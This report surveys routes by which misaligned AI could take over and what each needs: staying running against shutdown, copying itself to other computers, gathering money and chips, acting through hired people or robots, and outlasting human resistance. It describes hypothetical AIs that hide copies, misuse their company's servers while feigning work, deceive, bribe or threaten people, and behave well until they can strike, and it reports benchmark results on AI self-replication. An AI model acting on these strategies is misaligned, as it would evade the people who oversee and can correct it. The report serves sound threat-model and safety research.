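# Routes to AI takeover and the capabilities each would require

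## What an AI takeover is and how lists of routes came about

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future, and people cannot reverse it. These decisions include whether states go to war, what the world's power stations and factories are used for, and which AI systems are built next. A program that defrauds a bank has not taken over, and neither has one that blacks out a country for a week, because people repair the grid and continue to decide how to use it.

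Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, uses the term a little more narrowly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he counts something as a takeover only if AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He distinguishes this from a group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else, and from AI making the world too complex for anyone to steer. The definition above also excludes the case where a group of people seizes power, but it does not require AI systems to seize power. It therefore also covers a case where people hand decisions to AIs year by year, then find that the AIs have goals they reject and that nobody can take the decisions back.

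A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Suppose a city that wants less crime trains a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes, because the training rewards that too.

A route is a distinct way for an AI to get from its starting position to control. Most takeover scenarios involve several steps, and the route is named after the step that contributes most to gaining control. For example, if an AI bribes a technician, breaks into a laboratory's computers and then builds a weapon no army can counter, the route is technological, because the bribe and the break-in would have achieved very little without the weapon.

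Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely at a computer, such as writing and testing software or running a purchasing department by email. Superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best people or organisations at a given task. It may be superhuman at only that task, like a Go program that can beat every living player but can't book a train.

A route's required capability is the least skill that would give an AI a realistic chance of success by that route, given its number of copies and its access. Access can matter more than skill. Kaj Sotala (2018) pointed out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence. He added that the skill at biological attack needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's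 biological defences are. Required capability therefore changes with the positions people give to AI and the defences they build against it.

### Whether an AI could, and whether it would

Discussions of takeover often confuse whether an AI could take over with whether any AI would try. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, treats these questions separately. One category covers AIs that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Another covers dangerous capabilities, which can cause large-scale harm when used by a person or a misaligned AI, or through a malfunction.

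This report covers whether an AI could take over, and leaves aside the dispute about whether one would try. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AIs will seek and acquire substantial power, but he guesses that they will not seek it insatiably, and he quotes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who called existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". A reader who agrees with either of them may still want to know what an AI that did try would need, because the answer affects how soon the question of motive becomes pressing. If only a machine far more capable than any human institution could take over, the goals of systems with ordinary professional skills matter much less than if those systems could take over by acting together.

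### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ran an online reading group on it that autumn. The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) carried the announcement, from a MIRI research assistant named Katja Grace. Her summary of the sixth chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), gives the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought might matter most to an AI bent on control:

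- Intelligence amplification would let an AI raise its own intelligence.
- Strategizing would let it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation would let it talk its way out of human control, win support and steer what people do.
- Hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, or escape confinement.
- Technology research would let it create military force, surveillance or space transport.
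- Economic productivity would let it earn the money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, a much higher bar than outperforming the best expert. An AI would not need all six superpowers at the outset, because it could use some skills to develop others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked.

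That idea shapes the scenario Bostrom attached to the list. Researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at helping to improve itself. Once it does most of the improving, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI gains any superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret, behaving well and escaping from human control if it has to, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing its opponents at the start. By then it has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination", in the wording Sotala quotes.

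The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace included in her summary, doubted the link from intelligence to power that all this depends on. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer may stand to a person as an elephant does to a mouse. In the reading group's discussion, several participants attributed human power to culture, meaning the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. One concluded that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power, but that an AI that also had humanity's accumulated knowledge and skills might have it. This seems right as far as it goes. Davis's point counts against the idea that intelligence produces power by itself. It has less force against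 a system that starts out with most of what people have written down, and it leaves open how much more power each further gain in intelligence would bring.

### Grace's request for mechanisms

A list of skills does not explain how a takeover would happen. Before the book came out, Grace posted *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) on MIRI's behalf. An AI begins, as she put it, as the "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere", and every takeover scenario needs some mechanism by which it gets from there to controlling a lot of physical resources.

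Grace already had one classic example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the worry about superintelligence. In his story, an AI works out how proteins fold, has commercial laboratories make molecules to its design, and finds somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining them. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has full nanotechnology. Grace asked what else an AI might do if it had no solution to protein folding and no laboratory to contact. She wanted suggestions that would take an AI from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, especially ones that looked plausible with the technology ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years, by 2029. She therefore asked contributors to limit their use of advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers. She wanted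 concrete routes because they would help people prepare, and because a specific, plausible picture of disaster probably motivates people more than an abstract argument does.

Some respondents criticized the second reason. One complained that, without stated assumptions about technology or the AI's motives, she was collecting horror stories. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every clerk with a slide rule, and ends up handling the accounts of every large company and so ruling the world. The parody illustrates a serious objection to takeover stories, which often credit the AI with a tool that the underlying technology would have given everyone anyway. An AI has no lead if its rivals all have the same tool. Anyone proposing a route that depends on an invention therefore has to explain why the AI would get it first, or why others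 could not copy it in time.

Many of the replies described routes that required no new inventions. Respondents proposed an AI that spreads from one poorly secured computer to the next, an AI that builds a very successful and legal business, and an AI whose advice is so good that organisations that follow it outgrow those that don't. Someone asked in response whether an AI at the head of a company could make it do anything, such as have a team of scientists start producing nerve gas, or only what a chief executive may do, such as negotiate a merger.

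### Destroying and governing

The respondents also disagreed about whether the power to destroy something gives control over it, a question that matters for every route. One thought that an AI could rule by threat, with hidden means of mass killing, citing a line from the novel *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. Another drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Stuxnet, the computer worm that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, arguing that the attackers could wreck the machines but could not have run the Iranian nuclear programme by remote control to make bombs for themselves.

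People obey a threat only while they believe it, and they have less reason to believe it if carrying it out would ruin whoever made it. An AI that threatened to kill people would have this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, notes that even a superhumanly persuasive AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. If it killed the people who run the power stations and chip plants, its own machines would eventually stop. A weapon would not give it those workers' cooperation or a way to replace them, and it would need one or the other to govern.

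Sotala calls the lesser position, in which an AI could do terrible damage and still lose, a major strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage if its lead is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious global harm and at least ten million deaths.

An AI might attempt a takeover even if it is unlikely to succeed. Sotala imagines two AIs, each of which could achieve domination if it prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its overall odds are best, even if they are slim. An AI might also seek only enough autonomy to hold off more powerful AIs, rather than domination. A failed attempt could make the next one easier by straining institutions and making long-term planning harder.

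Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Takeover as defined above requires disenfranchisement, so an AI that incapacitated billions by releasing a plague would not have taken over if the survivors remained in charge. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting it to become that powerful remains speculative.

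### From one superintelligence to many ordinary AIs

In Bostrom's scenario, a single AI outdoes the rest of the world, and for some years most discussion focused on that scenario. Sotala objected that this was too narrow. People worry about superintelligence because, by assumption, it has the abilities needed to take over the world, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, whether or not it was superintelligent. He named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates for these "crucial capabilities" and said there were surely more.

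In his June 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguished two routes to takeover, a distinction later writers have mostly kept. He first recaps the older case, in which a superintelligent system manipulates people and invents overpowering technology. He then argues that AIs with only human-level skills could also win if there were enough of them and they coordinated. Scott Alexander's *Tales of takeover in CCF world* describes the same divide as one between two schools of thought. In Yudkowsky's, a superintelligence quickly takes over, while in Open Philanthropy's, the danger begins after people hand large parts of the economy to millions of near-human-level assistants.

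More recent catalogues give the routes separate entries. TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* cites Karnofsky's essay and describes AIs in different roles that together cause humans to lose control. Another entry, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, describes a single AI that works through communication and long-range planning. Each entry has its own list of dangerous capabilities. TakeoverBench says it cannot predict how a takeover would unfold, and claims only that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities.

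### An ordering by capability

Together, these works suggest three levels, ordered from the most capable AI to the least, though none of them sets out all three as a scheme.

| Level | Step that does most of the work | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman technology | Inventing weapons or means of production that nobody else can match | Research ability beyond that of the best human institutions, and a way to get the results built |
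| Superhuman strategy and manipulation | Outplanning opponents and moving people to act, with technology that already exists | Planning and persuasion clearly better than those of the best people and organisations |
| Human-level coordinated action | Large numbers of AIs working together | The skills of a good remote worker, many copies, and the ability to collude |

The boundary between the upper two levels is the least firm. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions technology design and strategic scheming together, as powers through which superhuman AI might rapidly destroy humanity. Technology design ranks higher here because an inventor has to outdo the world's research and then get something manufactured, whereas a schemer works with what already exists. But AI ability is uneven. Bales counts protein structure prediction among the things AI already does far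 better than people, and an AI could well surpass people in one branch of science before it could outwit a government.

The middle level also needs a boundary. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) draws a narrow one that excludes incentives as well as sound, unbiased argument. It excludes incentives because a bribe changes the facts a person responds to, while persuasion changes what the person believes about them. That makes sense for a study of persuasion, but an AI attempting a takeover would be unlikely to limit itself to persuasion, so the middle level should include bribes and threats as well as lies. It should not include actions that bypass people. In the paper's example, an AI that slips a vulnerability into code has influenced nobody, but it is trying to influence a person once it defends that code in the review comments.

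Hacking is not confined to one level. *AI can win a conflict against us* describes a hypothetical superintelligence with more ability than thousands of the most talented hackers working for millennia, and a route that relied on break-ins alone might need that much ability. Competent, ordinary break-ins require much less. They mainly support other routes by providing money, computers and hiding places, so they fit the lowest level as well as the highest. Two more of Bostrom's superpowers also apply at more than one level. Money is useful on any route, and intelligence amplification is a way to move from one level to the next.

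Routes in which people hand authority to an AI require the least capability, along with coordinated action, because the AI is given access it would otherwise need skill to get. Sotala lists reasons why people might voluntarily free an AI or put it in charge, including competitive pressure, confidence in its safety, and desperation. The AI doesn't need a formal post. He describes one that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong and whose human colleagues won't risk their jobs by going against it.

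## What every route has to achieve

Whether an AI invents a new weapon or persuades its way into a government ministry, it has to do five things to take over: keep running when people try to stop it, obtain money and computing power, act on the physical world, overcome or prevent resistance, and keep its hardware working afterwards. People may do some of this for it. A company that gives an AI a budget and a data centre has done the second task, and a government that lets one fly its drones has done much of the third. But all five still have to be done, and a plan that succeeds at four of them can fail at the fifth.

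### Staying switched on

The most common reply to any takeover story is that people could just switch the AI off, which is a good reply if the AI runs only on its developer's machines. A language model consists of its weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and software that runs them on specialised chips, so whoever controls the chips can stop the model. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single off switch exists, because a powerful system runs on many machines at once, and Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. That makes a shutdown slower and more expensive, but the company that controls the machines can still carry it out. This reply is weaker once a copy is running on a computer the company does not control, or once the people who could shut the AI down no longer want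 to.

Holden Karnofsky describes both possibilities in an appendix to his 2022 Cold Takes essay. AIs might recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover, and have them rent servers and buy property. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Alternatively, AIs might exploit security holes in their own company's servers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work hard for the company. If the AIs at such a base acquired enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. Karnofsky is imagining a large, coordinated population of AIs, which would also be harder to switch off because the economy would depend on it. All this would be much harder for one AI with a handful of copies, and losing a single site could destroy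 it.

People can try to stop an AI before or after it escapes. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and cut off the resources they need. Once an AI has spread around the world, the options are cruder. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. The first two would also deprive the public of electricity or communications, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before using them. An AI trying to avoid shutdown is therefore most vulnerable early, while it has few copies and stopping them would cause little disruption.

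### Copying itself onto other computers

Researchers have measured self-proliferation more closely than any other part of this task. An AI self-proliferates when it copies itself onto computers its operators do not control and keeps those copies running. The main benchmark is RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its 20 evaluations cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, running a copy on it, and keeping access to it. In one task the AI has to pass the identity checks that financial services make on new customers, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

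The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. The institute adds that the evaluations are simplified, and that models are unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, where they would need to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It has not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate.

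Having to complete several stages in sequence greatly lowers an AI's chance of success. With an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. An AI that can fail unnoticed and keep trying will eventually succeed, but one whose first failure is detected may get no second chance. Retries also affect how to interpret another RepliBench result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds only once in fifteen tries has a roughly even chance of being credited with solving it.

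In 2025 the models were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at the later ones, installing a copy and keeping access to it. Newer models have partly overcome that weakness. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research told a model on one computer to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable one, copy a language model onto it, and get the copy to answer questions, all without human help. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 (March 2026) did in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

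The Claude models rarely failed because they couldn't break in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the second computer in all 37 runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6's big improvement was in setting up the copy, where the UK institute had found models weak a few months earlier.

Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT copy Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Qwen models did copy themselves, with a large version succeeding in 19% of runs and a newer, smaller one in 33%, again leaving out refusals. In another test, the researchers gave the smaller model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack. The researchers then ended the experiment.

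The test was easier than a real attack would be. Each target had one known type of flaw and none of the defences that a real company would have, and the model knew which machine to attack. Each target also had the powerful chips that a copy needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. An advanced commercial model would also have to steal its own weights first, and might need far more hardware to run them. But a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a business to detect an intrusion.

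Other assessments are more cautious, partly because they rely on older systems. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 studies, covering systems only up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it conflicted. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how to use public information to detect an AI outside human control, also treats fully autonomous replication as beyond current agents, but bases this on the UK institute's work from 2025. The Palisade runs make that judgement look out of date for poorly defended test networks. Nobody has shown that it is out of date for the open internet, and perhaps nobody responsible will, because a realistic experiment would require releasing a self-copying AI. Uuk and colleagues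 make a similar point about the most dangerous properties in general.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control would require an AI to combine several capabilities over a long period in real environments. The report judged this to be beyond current systems. A copy that survives for an afternoon has done very little of what a takeover requires. Developers also seem less worried than before about replication as a warning sign. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped replication from the capability thresholds for one of its levels of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

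### Money and computing power

Every extra copy needs a chip to run on, and an AI can earn, steal or be given the money to pay for one. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could make money by trading on financial markets or inventing things, and could have human allies hold it for them. An AI might also take over other people's computers instead of paying for its own. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, which used an AI model to plan a separate attack on each target. The worm ran the model on computers it had already taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. Because the model's weights were public, no AI company could have stopped the worm by refusing to serve the model. People built the worm and released it on a test network, but the experiment shows that an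 AI can obtain computing power without paying for it.

Getting enough hardware is harder. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single chip the smaller Qwen model needs costs one to two dollars an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. At one copy per chip, a thousand copies would cost up to about $18 million a year, which a successful fraud might cover. A million copies would need a million chips and cost up to about $18 billion a year. Better software could reduce the bill by running several copies on each chip, but a more capable model would raise it again. An AI might therefore find enough hardware to survive long before it found enough to compete with a government.

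People can make it harder for an AI to gather resources by checking the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips, freezing suspicious accounts and watching for unexplained use of their own machines. *Signals in the Noise* expects early attempts to leave obvious traces, though a more capable agent might spread out its activity and use a legitimate business as cover. The attempt is most likely to fail when it has to grow, because the purchases it then needs are large enough to attract attention.

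### Acting on the physical world

An AI on a server can't do physical work, such as replacing a fuse, so it has to get people or machines to do it. For now that mostly means people. Karnofsky compares AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. They could hire contractors, deceive officials and operate any equipment connected to a network. People who are paid and given plausible instructions don't need to know who is behind them.

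In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon robots could take over this work. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robotics for years. Cotra believes that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She accepts that they are not very useful yet, but suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body also works for decades and heals from cuts, whereas a prototype robot may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few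 days.

Lee thinks that an AI could run a society through people long before robots could replace them. The people would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what the AI told them. He thinks, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with this. While the AI still depends on people, their ability to refuse is the main safeguard. They can also report what the AI asked for or do the work badly. The more people a plan needs, the more likely one of them is to do so. Firms can help by checking unusual orders with someone in person and by keeping a manual override on their machines.

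### Overcoming or forestalling resistance

Governments have armies, police forces and control over electricity supplies, so an AI that reveals itself too soon has to survive an organised response. It could try to defeat that response, deter it, or prevent people from agreeing that they need one. Preventing agreement requires the least force. Karnofsky expects some warning signs of a takeover, but compares it to a revolution, where people can go quickly from grumbling to open fighting once they see a chance of success. He also thinks an AI base might look like a place where AIs want autonomy and do some unethical things, without anyone being sure how serious the threat is.

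That uncertainty was a problem in the crisis exercise that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes. Participants played senior US national security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to establish who was behind the attack, because international responses depended on it. Officials who blame a rival state for an AI's attack may retaliate against a government whose help they need. The exercise suggests preparing ways to identify an AI attack and share the evidence with other countries, including hostile ones, though it can't show whether a real defence would work.

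An AI attempting takeover is in danger from the time people recognise it as an enemy until it is safe from them. A single AI that can hide its copies but can't defend any of them has to avoid being recognised as an enemy at all, perhaps for years. An AI with allies inside several governments could survive a good deal of suspicion.

### Keeping the hardware going

If an AI completed the first four tasks by killing everyone, it would then face the problem Bengio and colleagues raised, that machines stop when nobody is left to maintain them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats solving this problem as a milestone for AI progress. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. This standard is demanding because it covers growth as well as upkeep. The AIs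 would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build power plants to run them.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would destroy itself too. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra, who is far more impressed by AI than Lee is, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

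The AI could learn all the necessary skills before it struck. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to test them, and that people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they could detect deceptive intentions. The AI could also force or persuade the people who already have the skills to work for it, but that is harder than winning over a few people in one laboratory, because the skilled people are numerous and live in many countries.

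Others argue that this underestimates what a resourceful AI could do with what was left. In one version of this argument, the AI survives on a single chip, powered by a solar panel, and controls two robots. The robots scavenge more panels and chips from empty houses and data centres, run another copy of the AI on each chip, and build more robots from spare parts. The AI has no competitors, so it can take decades to do this. It might also make chips in a much simpler way than today's industry does, because it wouldn't mind if its factories were slow and very large.

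The obvious weakness is electricity. Without people, the grid could fail within days, and an AI that depended on it would stop before its robots had built anything. So the argument works only if the AI has an independent power supply from the start and robots good enough to maintain it. Chip wear seems less decisive. An AI that had inherited the world's data centres could run a tenth of its chips at a time and store the rest. If stored chips did not deteriorate, a lifetime of five to seven years would stretch to 50 or 70, though the AI could run only a tenth as many copies of itself. That might cover even the decades that Lee thinks the factories would take to restart. It is harder to say whether a few clumsy robots could do the thousands of different jobs involved.

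*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that robots would have to build more robots, that chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that the process might take about a year. The robotic economy would need to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and be able to survive retaliation, which would make it hard to hide. A year seems very fast, given that nobody has built a chip factory that runs without people. New manufacturing technology could remove the need for most of this industry, but that would be a different route because it would depend on an invention.

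### Waiting for people to automate the economy

If companies want to replace their workers with robots, a misaligned AI can behave well and wait until they've done so, instead of having to replace the workers itself. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can, because customers want more chips than the factories can supply. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist by about 2031 and is more likely than not by 2036. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

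The forecasts depend heavily on robots. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have made a million after about seven years and ten million after about ten. Cotra thinks AIs would need millions of bodies of some kind to sustain a civilisation of reasonable size, so her forecast is possible if rapid doubling has already begun and the robots last. But if each robot breaks after a week, as Lee fears, most of those millions would be scrap. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable ones, and he doesn't think anyone has built such a robot yet.

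Lee also doubts that automation will be complete. A firm can often save most of its labour costs with a cheap machine that does 95% or 99% of a job and a person who does the rest. The remaining work would be spread over mines, forests and telephone poles around the world, so even a highly automated economy could need millions of people. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would eventually take on all these odd jobs at once, much as language models learned to write both essays and code through the same broad training. She also expects AIs to learn what chip workers know, either from training on their jobs or by trial and error. Lee has the stronger case about the next few years, since today's robots can't do the work. His case for a 50-year wait is weaker, because it assumes that much better AI would not greatly speed up robot design.

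### What dependence on people does to the timing

An AI that took over before it could replace human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working. It would have to feed them, pay or threaten them, and prevent strikes and sabotage. Cotra thinks AIs could take over and keep control while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. People would then be working under a government they could no longer remove. AI's dependence on human industry therefore makes early extinction much less likely than early takeover, and an argument against early extinction shouldn't reassure anyone about early takeover.

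Waiting is risky for the AI as well. Its developer might discover its goals, or replace it with a newer model that has different ones, and a rival AI might act first, as Sotala pointed out. An AI that expected to be replaced next month might gamble on a poor plan this month. It might also overestimate how well it could manage without people, or have goals that didn't require it to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges the last possibility and compares it to murder-suicide among humans, but thinks that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power.

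The more people an AI still depends on, the harder a takeover is. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to control whole countries. If it needs only a few thousand, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She would like someone to map the supply chain from mines to data centres, count the people it still needs, and track how quickly that number falls.

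## Routes through superior technology and weapons

The most demanding way to take over is to invent technology that nobody else can match. An AI would first improve its own research ability, then develop technology that people lack, get it built before anyone stops it, and use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) among the destructive technologies that very fast AI progress could bring. Some would be much harder to produce than others. A drone swarm needs ordinary factories, whereas a molecular machine that copies itself might need only a small laboratory to begin with.

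*Superintelligence 8* lists four phases in Bostrom's story of the seed AI: pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. *Superintelligence* describes the AI as "strongly superintelligent" by the end of the self-improvement phase. By the time it acts openly, it is capable enough that it no longer needs to hide.

Bostrom thinks people can predict that the AI would win without knowing what weapons or other means it would use, much as a beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. He attaches two conditions: the AI has no intellectual peers, and people have not arranged effective safeguards in advance. The first condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2014, because several companies now have models of similar ability.

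### How far self-improvement gets an AI

Bostrom expressed the speed of self-improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply steady effort and the difficulty stays the same, the system improves by the same amount every year. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, much of the effort starts to come from the AI itself. Suppose a system twice as capable supplies twice the effort. If improvement gets no harder, progress is then twice as fast, and growth becomes exponential. If each doubling of ability also makes the next gain twice as hard, the two effects cancel, and the system goes back to improving by the same amount every year.

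Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to fall. He concluded that the rise to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he didn't exclude decades. Grace laid out the argument step by step in her reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, but she didn't think it was sound.

AI companies have begun to measure how much of this effort their own systems supply. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rise is still good evidence that AI is supplying more of the effort. The figure doesn't show how much faster the research goes as a result, because the 26% could include many tasks that were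 not delaying the research.

Self-improvement gives an AI skills it could use to pursue other routes to takeover, for example by inventing a weapon, breaking into a bank or winning over a minister. It does not by itself give the AI control of anything. An AI that has made itself a brilliant chemist still runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can still turn it off. Self-improvement may not even give the AI a lead if rival companies have AIs that improve at the same pace.

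### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology argument

In a later version of Yudkowsky's story, the AI again orders molecules from commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting helper to combine them. The resulting crude machinery builds what he calls "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same time.

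He offers this plan as a lower bound. If it works, a superintelligence could use it, but a superintelligence would be cleverer than he is and would presumably find a better one. The plan requires no army or robot workforce, and it gives nobody a chance to retaliate. The AI has to make only a few of the machines, because they copy themselves. If each machine took a day to build a copy, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 days.

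The design stage requires enormous skill. The AI has to design a machine unlike anything that exists and get it right after very few tests, because a lab helper asked to run years of experiments would wonder what they were for. A plan sets a lower bound only if it would work, so much of the dispute is about whether anyone could build such machines.

Yudkowsky takes bacteria as evidence that someone could build microscopic machines that copy themselves, since bacteria already are such machines. Evolution produced them by accumulating small changes, each of which had to be useful at the time, but an engineer can make several changes together that would be useless separately. Yudkowsky therefore expects designed machines to outperform living ones by a wide margin, just as diamond is stronger than flesh.

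The blogger bhauth disputes the chemistry in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Evolution has produced strong materials where strength was useful, such as spider silk, which can have a higher tensile strength than steel. Bones contain calcium phosphate and not diamond because the ingredients of calcium phosphate dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them to where the bone is growing. Growing diamond requires highly reactive substances, which form only under extreme conditions that a microscopic machine can't contain.

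This is a strong objection to diamond but a weaker one to the rest of the argument. A self-copying machine could be dangerous without being made of diamond, just as plague bacteria are dangerous without it. But the objection does undermine the idea that evolution left easy improvements for any good engineer to find. One of bhauth's readers also pointed out that people can already make very strong materials, and that this hasn't given anyone a superweapon.

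### What happened when scientists tried

Scientists have made one serious attempt to build the kind of factory the story requires. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and followed the ideas of Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed molecular manufacturing. In ordinary chemistry, people mix substances and the molecules collide at random. The collaboration wanted to place atoms with a microscopic tool, then build complex structures that way, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could build another factory. It expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

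The project never placed even one pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, the tool can hold the atoms only by forming a chemical bond with them, and it must then break that bond without pulling them off the surface. In one computer simulation, a tool with a germanium tip left the atoms on the surface in one run out of five, and a tool with a silicon tip never did. In a later and more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe.

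Nobody could settle the question by experiment. The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond for ten months and got a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear view of the atoms, the team couldn't have told whether a tool had placed any, so it switched to silicon. After that, the calculations about the best tool for diamond had little practical use. The physicist notes that a theorist could easily have missed this sort of problem.

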